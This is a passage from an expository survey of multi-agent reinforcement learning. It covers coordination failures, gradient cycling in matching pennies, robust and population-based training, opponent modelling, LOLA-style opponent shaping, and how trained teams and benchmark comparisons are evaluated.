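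The method also did well where coordination takes many steps. In a foraging task with a reward of 1 for collecting food together and a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt, only Pareto Actor-Critic and its variant for larger teams earned clearly more than zero with two agents. In Boulder Push, where pushing alone carries a penalty of 0.1, Pareto Actor-Critic's returns were negative for the first half of training and then rose above every other method's. Such a long period of negative returns is tolerable in a simulator but could be expensive on real robots. The assumption about partners is also dangerous outside the training team, because an agent that chooses *a* with an unfamiliar partner who prefers *b* loses 30.

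Finding the maximum means checking every combination of the partners' actions. If each agent has five actions, an agent in a team of three has 25 combinations to check, and an agent in a team of ten has nearly two million. The variant for larger teams, PACDCG, approximates the joint value as a sum of terms for single agents and pairs. It solved the two-agent climbing game but not the three-agent one, where the reward depends on all three actions at once.

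Taking the maximum also tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. In the foraging task, targets that used one real reward before the critic's estimate led to inflated values and significantly lower returns. Using two, five or ten real rewards fixed this. But those rewards depend on what the partners actually did, so using enough of them would turn the critic back into an ordinary one.

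### Exploring together

None of these methods can favour a joint action that the team has never tried, unless the critic's estimate of its value happens to be right. If the climbing agents have settled on *b* and each chooses at random in 10% of games, both choose *a* once in 900 games. If each always chose *a* when exploring, both would choose it once in 100 games. If they also explored in the same games, using a shared random seed, they would both choose *a* once in ten games, and neither would ever try it alone.

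Optimistic estimates can direct exploration, as they do in recent work. To share a seed, agents only need to agree on it before training. But both ideas need some clue about where to look. Christianos and colleagues estimate that ten agents on a 20-by-20 grid could face 10²⁶ states, each with about a million joint actions. They therefore limited their tests with many agents to tasks where ordinary rewards already guide agents towards success. Those tests show that PACDCG can run with seven or nine agents, but they don't show that it can get such a team out of a poor equilibrium.

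### Risk-seeking agents and tasks without a safe option

Hysteretic and lenient rules began as heuristics. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar effect from the mathematics of risk. Their agents value uncertain rewards by

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa r}\big]$$

which approaches the ordinary average when $\kappa$ is near 0 and the maximum when $\kappa$ is large. The same number is the best average reward that any alternative policy could earn, minus a penalty for how far that policy departs from the current one. With $\kappa = 0.2$ and a random partner, agent 1's actions in the climbing game are worth 6.0, 2.6 and 4.3, so *a* leads.

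The decentralised version learns from sampled rewards and its derivation assumes deterministic transitions, so random rewards can still mislead it. With $\kappa = 0.3$, it estimates the value of the gamble between 14 and 0 as 11.7, which is more than the certain 11.

In a small grid world where Zhang and colleagues could compute the values exactly, ordinary learners gathered at a safe but inferior spot, while risk-seeking learners gathered at the best one. The evidence from sampled data is weaker. On a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the best of three risk-seeking settings scored 169.2 (standard deviation 1.6), compared with 167.9 (2.0) for hysteretic learning and 167.1 (4.1) for ordinary Q-learning. With ten seeds, these gaps could easily be chance, although Zhang and colleagues call the improvement consistent.

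*Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a safe, non-cooperative option whenever one is available. The paper therefore generates training tasks together with a check on how much cooperation each one requires. The climbing game shows why removing the safe option can work. Without the safe action *c*, if the partner chooses at random, *a* is worth −9.5 to either agent and *b* is worth −11.5, so even ordinary learners start moving towards the payoff of 11.

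## Training against opponents that adapt

Optimistic agents can abandon a poor joint policy because the whole team gains from the better outcome. When agents' interests conflict, there may be no outcome they all prefer, and simple learning algorithms may never converge.

The simplest example is matching pennies. Two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins a point from agent 2 if the coins match, and loses a point to agent 2 if they differ. Either way, the loser would have won by showing the other side. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent picks heads or tails with equal probability and earns 0 on average.

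### Circling the equilibrium

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 show heads. Agent 1's average payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and agent 2's is the negative of that. If each follows the gradient of its own payoff with step size $\alpha$, the updates are

$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha(4q - 2), \qquad q \leftarrow q - \alpha(4p - 2)$$

Suppose they start at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$ with a step size of 0.05. Agent 1 favours heads, so agent 2 moves towards tails, and $q$ falls to 0.48. Agent 1 then has a reason to show fewer heads, and the next step takes the pair to 0.596 and 0.46. Every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$. A full circle takes about 32 steps and nearly doubles the distance. After 86 steps, $q$ reaches 1, which means agent 2 always shows heads. From then on, only the limits of 0 and 1 stop the circle from growing.

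In the breakfast game, each agent gains by following the other. In matching pennies, agent 1 gains by following agent 2, and agent 2 gains by moving away from agent 1.

This calculation has no sampling noise or outdated data, because both agents have the exact payoffs and each other's exact probabilities. A better critic would not help, since it could only estimate slopes the agents already have. A step size of 0.005 slows the growth to about 6% per circle but does not stop it.

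Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analysed all games with two players and two actions each in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*. With infinitely small gradient steps, the strategies in matching pennies circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. In general, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the players' average payoffs converge to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium. This also holds for finite steps that shrink over time. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that training has finished. In matching pennies, the long-run average payoff can stay at 0 while both policies keep changing, and the policy saved at the end may be easy to exploit.

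### Policy ensembles

If agent 2 shows heads 60% of the time, agent 1's best response is to always show heads, which earns 0.2 per game on average. If agent 2 then switches to always showing tails, agent 1 loses 1 in every game. An even mix earns an average of 0 against both versions of agent 2, but training against the first version moves agent 1 towards always showing heads. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that independent learners overfit to their training partners in this way, and more severely when they could see less of the environment.

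Lowe and colleagues tried to reduce this overfitting in MADDPG by giving each agent an ensemble of $K$ sub-policies. At the start of each episode, the program picks one sub-policy at random for each agent. Each sub-policy has its own replay buffer and learns only from the episodes it played. Each sub-policy therefore has to cope with several versions of every opponent.

They used three sub-policies per agent in two of the tasks and two per agent in predator–prey. In keep-away and physical deception, an adversary tries to occupy a landmark that the other side is protecting or hiding, and the table gives the average number of frames it spent there. In predator–prey, the adversary is the prey, and the table gives its average number of collisions with predators, so a lower number is better for the adversary.

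| Who has an ensemble | Keep-away | Physical deception | Predator–prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 7.94 | 4.25 | 0.201 |
| Cooperating agents only | 7.74 | 4.10 | 0.211 |
| Adversary only | 8.35 | 5.55 | 0.125 |
| Both sides | 8.11 | 4.44 | 0.170 |

Ensembles helped both sides in all three tasks. Against opponents with a single policy, an ensemble improved the adversary's result by 5%, 31% and 38%. It improved the cooperating agents' result by only 3% to 5%, and the table has no error bars, so those gains could be chance. Lowe and colleagues emphasise the difference between the second and third rows, but that comparison changes both sides at once, which makes the effect look larger.

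The training objective does not keep the sub-policies different. In matching pennies, two sub-policies facing the same opponents would receive the same gradient, so their average would spiral outwards as a single policy does, but more slowly. An ensemble protects an agent only if separate data and random starting points happen to produce varied behaviour, and only as much as that behaviour varies.

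### Preparing for the worst case

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, instead trained each agent as if all the others were trying to harm it. Their method, M3DDPG, changes MADDPG's critic target to

$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{\mathbf{a}'_{-i}} \bar Q_i(\mathbf{x}', a_i', \mathbf{a}'_{-i})$$

The actor's update uses the same minimum. Finding it exactly would take too long with continuous actions and a neural network, so M3DDPG moves each other agent's action one small step in the direction that most reduces agent $i$'s value:

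$$a_j^* = a_j - \eta_j \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

In a continuous version of matching pennies, the agents choose the numbers $p$ and $q$, and agent 1 receives $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. At $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the slope of agent 1's payoff in $p$ is 0, so MADDPG would not change $p$. The payoff rises with $q$ at a rate of 0.4, so with $\eta = 0.05$, M3DDPG computes agent 1's update as if $q$ were 0.48. The slope in $p$ is then −0.08, and a learning rate of 0.05 takes $p$ to 0.596. If both agents train this way with exact critics and current actions, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 2% per step instead of growing.

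The size of the imagined step is hard to choose. If it is zero, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG, and if it is too large, the agents may fail to learn. Setting the step to a fixed multiple of the gradient made training very unstable, so Li and colleagues scaled it to a set length, or to a set fraction of the action's size. They tried fractions of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

M3DDPG was tested on four of MADDPG's tasks with competing sides. In every task, the cooperating side scored highest when it used M3DDPG against a MADDPG adversary, and lowest when it used MADDPG against an M3DDPG adversary. In a harder test, the trained team was held fixed while a new adversary was trained from scratch, with a reward equal to the negative of the team's. M3DDPG teams scored higher than MADDPG teams in all four tasks. This is better evidence of robustness because the new adversary was trained only to exploit the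 team.

A single small step can miss the worst action. A robot might lose a little reward if another robot drifts slightly left, but far more if the other turns sharply right into its path. M3DDPG would prepare for the drift rather than the turn. *ROMAX* (2021) shows mathematically that one gradient step gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. Other robust methods have the same problem. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), ROM-Q did well against the adversaries it met in training but failed against the strongest ones at test time.

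*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) argues that the worst-case objective makes each agent's problem stationary, because the imagined opponents' behaviour depends only on the agent's own reward. This is true if the minimum is taken exactly, over all the actions the opponents could take. But M3DDPG starts from the other agents' actual actions and changes them slightly, so its targets still move as those agents learn.

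Pessimism also lowers the reward when the partner is friendly. In the breakfast game, an agent that expects the worst should serve cereal 25% of the time, which guarantees an average reward of 0.75, although the pair could get 3. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that imagining smaller changes to team-mates' actions could improve the learned policies.

### Training against a population

Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains each player against its opponents' earlier policies. Each player has a growing set of frozen policies. A program plays the policies in these sets against each other, records the average payoffs in a table, and uses the table to choose a mixture of policies for each player. Each player then trains a new policy against the others' mixtures and adds it to its set.

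Suppose both agents in matching pennies start with one policy, "always heads". Agent 2's best response is "always tails", so it adds that policy to its set and gives it all the weight in its mixture. Agent 1 then adds "always tails" too. The table now contains the whole game, its equilibrium is the even mix, and no new policy can do better against that mix. If each agent responded only to the other's latest policy, they would keep switching for ever.

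The opponents stay frozen while a policy trains, so each round is a single-agent problem. Lanctot and colleagues point out that several older methods differ only in the mixture of opponent policies they train against. Independent learning puts all the weight on the opponent's current policy, fictitious play weights past policies equally, and double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but it may have to add every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors. Policies trained only against equilibrium mixtures can also be weak against opponents those mixtures leave out, so Lanctot and colleagues give every stored policy a minimum weight.

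The table grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. Lanctot and colleagues also built a parallel version that avoids storing the table and trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, each against the levels below. But those lower levels are still learning, so some of the non-stationarity returns.

Training the responses also takes many games, because every player needs its own training run in every round. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) collect one set of games per round and train all the players' responses on it. But these data cover only the actions that the current mixtures play. If both players always show heads, the data contain no tails, and agent 2 cannot discover that tails would win. Adding exploration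 to the data collection gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency. Alternating shared rounds with ordinary ones came close to PSRO's accuracy with far fewer games. Bighashdel and colleagues also report that PSRO-style methods were consistently harder to exploit than independent learning or centralised training.

### Modelling the opponent

Training against a population prepares an agent for many opponents, while opponent modelling helps it identify which one it is facing. The agent learns to predict another agent's actions, goals or type from past behaviour, and its policy uses the prediction. Examples include hyper-Q learning and Lowe and colleagues' learned policy models. *SOM* (2026) lists newer ones, including GSCU and MBOM. GSCU learns compact descriptions of opponents from stored data and trains one policy to respond to all of them. MBOM simulates several levels of reasoning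 about what the opponent will do.

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) tested opponent modeling in a game where two players compete for food on a small grid and can see only nearby cells. A transformer reads the learner's recent observations and maps where the opponent is probably heading. When the opponent reaches food, that food's cell becomes the training label for the steps leading up to it. A deep Q-network takes the map as an extra input. The transformer has to be trained first on games between scripted players, because otherwise its early maps are noise and the Q-network learns to ignore them permanently.

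On the map with scattered food, the learner with the model got at least 95% of an even share against its training opponent, compared with 77–88% for an ordinary learner. In three of the four settings that used one-step targets, some ordinary runs trained badly, finishing with as little as 47% of an even share, while the learner with the model never did. It also kept an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 goals against a food-seeking opponent it had not trained against.

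The advantage disappeared against an opponent that saw the whole grid and followed the learner, since a map of likely food targets contains little information about such an opponent. Replacing the map with zeros after training showed that the model had helped in two ways. Where food was dense, the learner kept its advantage without the map, so most of the benefit had come from steadier training. Where food was scattered, the learner still relied on the map during play, though less when it could see further. The training opponent followed a fixed script, so these results do not show how well the model would track an opponent that was also learning.

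A model of a learning opponent goes out of date. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers patterns that appear in most of an agent's successful episodes, such as fetching a key before going to a door. The guaranteed lifetime of such a pattern is inversely proportional to the other agents' learning rate. The guarantee is conservative. For example, it covers only five updates if the agent succeeds half the time, the pattern is 10 percentage points more common than required, an episode has ten transitions, and each update changes another agent's policy by 0.001 in total variation distance.

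The two agents in the opening example don't solve matching pennies because they don't account for how each other's probabilities will change. They already know the current probabilities, so a perfect model of the opponent's current policy would not solve the problem.

### LOLA: allowing for the opponent's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built that change into the update. Their method, LOLA, assumes that agent 2 is about to take one ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$. Agent 1 then adjusts its policy to improve its return after that step, and takes into account that its own policy affects which way agent 2 moves:

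$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \alpha\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the agents' expected returns, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their policy parameters. The first gradient is the ordinary one. In the last term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how agent 2's policy affects agent 1's return, and the mixed derivative measures how agent 1's policy changes agent 2's gradient.

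In matching pennies, the extra term for agent 1 is $-16\alpha\eta(p - 0.5)$, which always pulls $p$ towards 0.5. With both step sizes at 0.05, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 2% per step. M3DDPG's imagined step gives the same correction, because in this game the opponent's step that most improves its own payoff is also the one that most reduces agent 1's.

The result depends on the assumed step size. If each agent assumes that the other moves by 0.025 when the real step is 0.05, the pull almost exactly cancels the outward drift, and the pair keeps circling. The same happens if only one of them uses LOLA.

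Foerster and colleagues' best-known result is in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents each cooperate or defect. Each receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One good policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move.

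In a single round, LOLA would make no difference. Agent 2 gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever agent 1 does, so the mixed derivative is zero. In the repeated game, agent 1 can make cooperation the better choice for agent 2 by rewarding it in the next round. Agent 2's gradient then points towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1, and the extra term strengthens agent 1's policy of rewarding cooperation.

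The table gives results from 50 runs, with gradients either calculated exactly or estimated from sampled games. "Naive" agents follow their own gradients.

| Learners | Tit-for-tat (%) | Reward per round in the dilemma | Equilibrium in matching pennies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8 | −1.98 | 0.0 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0 | −1.06 | 98.8 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0 | −1.98 | 13.2 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4 | −1.17 | 93.2 |

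The rewards are clearer evidence than the tit-for-tat percentages. If 20.8% of naive pairs had really played tit-for-tat, their average reward would have been at least −1.79.

A LOLA agent paired with a naive one received −1.28 per round and the naive agent received −1.54, so either member of a naive pair would gain by switching to LOLA. Two LOLA agents received −1.04 each. An agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA gained nothing from the extra level of reasoning.

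LOLA requires agent 1 to know agent 2's policy parameters, reward function and step size, and its formula assumes that the step is small. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by estimating the parameters from observed actions. They tested this in Coin Game, where an agent gains a point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses two points if the coin is its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with the true parameters and about 60% of the time with estimated ones, while naive agents took coins regardless of colour.

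The assumption of a naive opponent is also false whenever both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) examines this inconsistency and notes that LOLA can push agents away from a stable solution. Neither agent can gain by changing its own policy at a stable solution, but $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ may not be zero there, so LOLA's extra term can keep changing agent 1's policy. *LOQA* (2024) describes stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a look-ahead method that has strong convergence guarantees.

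LOLA does not stop a team from settling into a poor equilibrium. When the ordinary gradient pushes both agents in the breakfast example towards pickles and vodka, LOLA's extra term has the same sign, so they move there faster.

### Shaping opponents without their gradients

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which works without calculating the opponent's update. An outer agent observes how an opponent's learning responds over many updates and adjusts an inner agent that plays the games. M-FOS therefore accounts for effects further ahead than LOLA, which covers a single step, but it requires one side to learn quickly and the other slowly.

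Advantage Alignment puts the idea into a form that PPO can use. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its modified advantage as

$$A_i^*(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = A_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \ne i} \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_i(s_k, \mathbf{a}_k)\Big) A_j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The inner sum is positive if the game has gone better than expected for agent $i$ so far. Suppose an action costs agent $i$ 0.5 and gives agent $j$ 1, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If the inner sum is +2, the modified advantage is +0.5, and agent $i$ learns to do the favour. If the sum is −2, the advantage is −1.5, and it learns to refuse. The formula therefore builds in a form of reciprocity, and it works with more than two agents.

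In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without a special shaping term. Their agents use networks with memory and play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. Each learner plays half its episodes against another learner and half against fixed strategies defined by five randomly chosen probabilities. The learner isn't told its opponent's type, so it has to infer this during the episode and adapt.

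Both of the training algorithms tested led to cooperation across ten seeds. When the learners played only each other, they ended up defecting. They also defected when they received their opponent's identity at the start, because this removed the need to adapt during play.

Weis and colleagues traced the effect in stages. An agent trained against the fixed strategies learned to adapt within an episode. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The results fit the explanation well, but the experiment covers only one two-player game. For one of the two algorithms, removing the fixed strategies also removed the pretraining on them, so that test does not isolate the effect of varied opponents during training.

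Language models can adapt to an opponent without further training. The method in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) simulates the opponent between rounds of a repeated negotiation and uses the results to choose what to do next.

### Reading the other agent's policy

An agent that could read its opponent's policy would not have to infer it. Reading a neural network's policy is impractical, because it may have millions of parameters, and networks with very different parameters can behave identically. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents policies as computer programs instead. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads one agent's code and writes a program for the other agent that responds to it. The system runs the new program, reports any errors and the rewards it earned, and prompts the model to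 revise it. The system alternates between the agents and returns the pair of programs with the highest total reward.

The pair quickly reached the best total of 22 in the climbing game, or 11 each, and the best total of 6 in an easier coordination game. In the penalty game, they found the best outcome within one update. On a foraging task, some episodes came close to the best known total of about 0.554, but average performance varied widely and fell late in the run.

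The climbing result is weaker evidence than it looks. A system that only responded to its partner's code could get stuck with both agents playing *b*, for a payoff of 7 each. But the language model also receives a description of the game, so it may simply have picked the highest payoff.

All the tasks were cooperative, so the experiments do not test the method where interests conflict. In theory, readable code could help there too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither player then gains by switching to a program that defects. But this works only if both players reveal their code and run exactly what they revealed. Lin and colleagues consider that requirement reasonable for cooperative teams, and for competitive games where one developer trains both sides.

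## Testing a trained team and comparing methods

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few others on tasks the authors chose. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) instead compares nine algorithms on the same 25 tasks. These include the climbing and penalty games, the particle world from the MADDPG experiments, and maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the StarCraft II benchmark on which MAPPO did well. They also include tasks from Level-Based Foraging, where agents on a grid collect food that may take several of them to lift, and the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), where robots fetch shelves and earn a reward only for a completed delivery.

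The table shows the best average return during training, over five seeds, for one task from each of the larger environments. A2C is a basic actor-critic method without PPO's clipping.

| Algorithm | Speaker–listener | StarCraft, MMM2 | Foraging, 4 agents | Warehouse, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | −18.4 | 13.7 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| Independent A2C | −12.6 | 10.7 | 0.99 | 26.3 |
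| Independent PPO | −13.1 | 11.4 | 0.98 | 31.8 |
| MADDPG | −13.6 | 4.0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| COMA | −30.4 | 7.0 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| A2C, central critic | −10.7 | 10.4 | 1.00 | 32.5 |
| MAPPO | −10.7 | 17.8 | 0.96 | 49.4 |
| VDN | −16.0 | 18.5 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| QMIX | −11.6 | 18.4 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

COMA and MADDPG came last or close to last on most tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute MADDPG's poor results to the biased gradient of the Gumbel-Softmax, and COMA's poor results to very high variance in its counterfactual advantage.

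Another possible cause is that learning a separate value for every action is too hard when almost every reward is zero. In the warehouse, all five algorithms that learn action values scored 1.2 or less, while all four that learn only state values scored above 26. Four of the five low scorers learned from replay and had a tenth as much data as the others, but the fifth, COMA, had the full 40 million steps.

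The two versions of A2C give the cleanest test of a centralised critic, because little else differs between them. The centralised critic raised the warehouse score from 26.3 to 32.5 but lowered the score on the StarCraft map called corridor from 18.6 to 9.0.

In the climbing game, both versions of A2C and both versions of PPO earned exactly 7 per round in every run, which is the payoff when both agents choose *b*. The reported averages and margins are consistent with two of the five independent Q-learning runs and one COMA run reaching the best payoff of 11. In the penalty game, all nine algorithms earned about 2 per round instead of 10 when the penalty was 25 or more. Matignon and colleagues' independent Q-learners had nearly always found the best outcome with a well-tuned exploration schedule, so the schedule can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

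### How the ranking stands now

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks without scripted enemies. The most consistent were MAPPO, A2C with a central critic, QPLEX (a more flexible relative of QMIX) and CDS, which builds on QPLEX and encourages agents to behave differently from each other. COMA was again among the weakest. The benchmark did not include MADDPG.

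No algorithm scored highest on every task. In a foraging task with seven agents, MAPPO scored 0.57 and QMIX 0.06, but in a cooperative version of Pong, QMIX scored 200 and MAPPO 13. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, A2C with a central critic scored 488 and MAPPO 0.3. HAPPO beat MAPPO on a hard warehouse task, 24.1 to 17.1, but scored zero on six of seven foraging tasks. HAPPO was the only algorithm whose agents did not share a network, so each of its networks had less data to learn from.

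These comparisons used default or previously published settings, with five seeds and 75% confidence intervals. With so few runs, a 75% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% one, so the gaps between methods look more certain than they are.

Results from 2026 do not settle whether PPO needs a centralised critic. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, MAPPO and independent PPO both did well in most scenarios, and independent PPO did better in three. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) found a much larger gap in a small warehouse with four robots, where independent PPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode and MAPPO made 0.12. Papoudakis and colleagues had found the opposite in a small four-robot warehouse, with returns of 19.8 for independent PPO and 27.0 for MAPPO. Both studies trained for 40 million steps, so the reversal probably comes from differences in the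 settings, the code or the version of the environment.

The ranking of methods can be very different when agents' interests partly conflict. In one group of tasks in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), COMA scored 804,437, second to a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic. A fixed tit-for-tat rule scored 610,835, MAPPO 89,460, random play 56,780 and independent PPO 38,490. The scores pool several environments, so one with large payoffs could dominate them. Even so, MAPPO's performance on tasks with shared rewards does not reliably predict how it will do on tasks like these.

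For a cooperative team, PPO is still the sensible first baseline, and running it with both kinds of critic takes little extra effort. Beating only COMA or MADDPG is little evidence that a new method is good, because both are among the weakest methods in these cooperative comparisons.

### StarCraft maps that a script can win

If a task always starts the same way and nothing in it is random, some fixed list of actions is as good as any policy. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how close SMAC comes to this. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that could see only their own identity and the time step. The critics still received the true state during training.

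On four maps, the blind MAPPO agents did as well as agents with normal observations. On several others they did worse but still won often. QMIX found good scripts on some maps where MAPPO had not, including MMM2. Both algorithms failed on only four maps: corridor; five marines against six; six hydralisks against eight zealots; and three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots. Even on those maps, a winning script might exist that the learners failed to find.

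A second test had a similar result. Ellis and colleagues trained a network to predict QMIX's joint values with every feature of the state and observations hidden. The network's typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%, so the time step alone nearly determined the values.

Three of the five hard maps on which MAPPO did well are among the four where the scripts failed, so those results are stronger evidence than the ones on easier maps. But a benchmark that scripts can win is a weak test of how well a method handles non-stationarity. When partners repeat the same moves in every episode, an agent can predict them from the time step alone and never has to deal with a partner reacting to something the agent cannot see.

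SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions in every episode, and gives each type of unit its own sight and attack range. Blind agents failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps. Hiding all the features raised the prediction error by at least 12% of the average value on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7% on the old maps. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically on SMACv2, so the centralised critic added little. QMIX did somewhat better overall, though this result comes from only three seeds.

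### Tasks with little hidden information

Agents need observations when a task is random, but they don't necessarily need memory. Testing them on a task they can solve without memory does not reveal the bias that a state-based critic showed in Dec-Tiger.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured how common such tasks are. They trained MAPPO and independent PPO on 37 scenarios, with and without memory, using ten seeds. Memory gave a significant advantage in 16 scenarios, including all three particle-world tasks and all 12 maps of the StarCraft-like SMAX, but in none of the 16 Overcooked kitchens. Good results in those kitchens therefore don't show whether a state-based critic is biased.

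The algorithm can also be the reason for a lack of improvement. In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and have to infer them from what others do, yet memory brought no significant improvement with MAPPO or independent PPO, apparently because these algorithms failed to make use of it.

Tessera and colleagues also tested whether one agent's private information helps to predict another's actions. They found that it did on 67% of the original-style SMAX maps and the same share of the SMACv2-style ones, so the redesign may not have increased the need to coordinate over hidden facts. However, the criterion is loose, because a scenario passes if its measured value exceeds the average value after shuffling the actions, which would happen about half the time even with unrelated agents.

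### Seeds, tuning and the choice of maps

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third of them gave no measure of uncertainty. Reported scores for QMIX on MMM2 varied between papers even when the game version and training time matched.

The number of seeds limits what a comparison can show. Some of the PPO results in StarCraft had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points between seeds. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for a method's average win rate is about ±37 points with five runs and ±21 with ten. Narrowing the interval for the difference between two methods to ±10 points would take about 70 runs of each.

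Tuning one method more than another can make it look better when the two are equally good. Suppose 50 settings of a new method are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 50 will on average score 11 points above their true level. If an equally good rival was tried with only one setting, the new method will on average appear 11 points better. Rerunning the chosen setting with fresh seeds removes this advantage.

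The choice of maps has a similar effect. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, in which QMIX beat VDN over 14 maps. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common kind of selection, the difference disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster.

Studies often rescale each task's returns so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average over tasks. A method's average therefore also depends on which other methods the study includes. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' tasks, where six agents unlock rooms by standing on pressure plates, MAPPO scored −494, QMIX −3,462 and COMA −12,360. QMIX's rescaled score is 0.75 when all three are compared, but 0 when COMA is left out.

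Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per method, equal computing budgets for tuning, and a fixed set of maps chosen by the benchmark's designers. They also recommend testing the best saved policy on 320 new episodes, so that a lucky evaluation during training does not become the final score. To combine results across tasks, they average the middle half of the scores, which a few extreme runs cannot distort, and compute a 95% confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the runs.

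### The distance from the best possible policy

Even a sound ranking of methods doesn't show how much better a team could do. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured this on a maintenance problem small enough for a planning algorithm to solve almost exactly. Up to four components wear out, and a separate agent decides when to inspect or repair each one. When all four components had to work, decentralised teams performed 0.3% worse on average than the near-optimal central controller. When one working component was enough, they performed 10.3% worse on average, and the best method performed 6.3% worse. The teams still consistently beat hand-designed maintenance rules, so a study that compared them only with those rules would have missed the gap.

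Spare components make coordination harder because the agents have to agree on which of them will make a repair. Suppose two components have failed, each repair costs 1, and having neither working costs 5. The total cost is 1 with one repair, 2 with two and 5 with no repairs, so one repair is best. The additive approximation that VDN uses, fitted to random choices, gives estimated costs of 0.75 for two repairs, 2.25 for one and 3.75 for no repairs. Both agents therefore repair, at twice the necessary cost. Bhustali and colleagues use a similar one-step game to show that value factorisation can fail in this way.

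The 10.3% is not due entirely to the learning algorithms. The central controller acts on every component's inspection results, while each decentralised agent may have to act without some of them. Comparing the teams with the best possible decentralised policy would separate the effect of poor learning from that of missing information.

### Changing the partners after training

A team's usual score measures how well its members do with the partners they trained with. Testing them with other partners takes little extra computation and shows how much the score depends on those partners. The table gives the rewards for two breakfast pairs from separate training runs, one of which settled on cereal with milk and the other on pickles with vodka.

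| Test | Cereal and milk pair | Pickles and vodka pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original partners | 3 | 1 |
| Freeze agent 1, retrain agent 2 | 3 | 1 |
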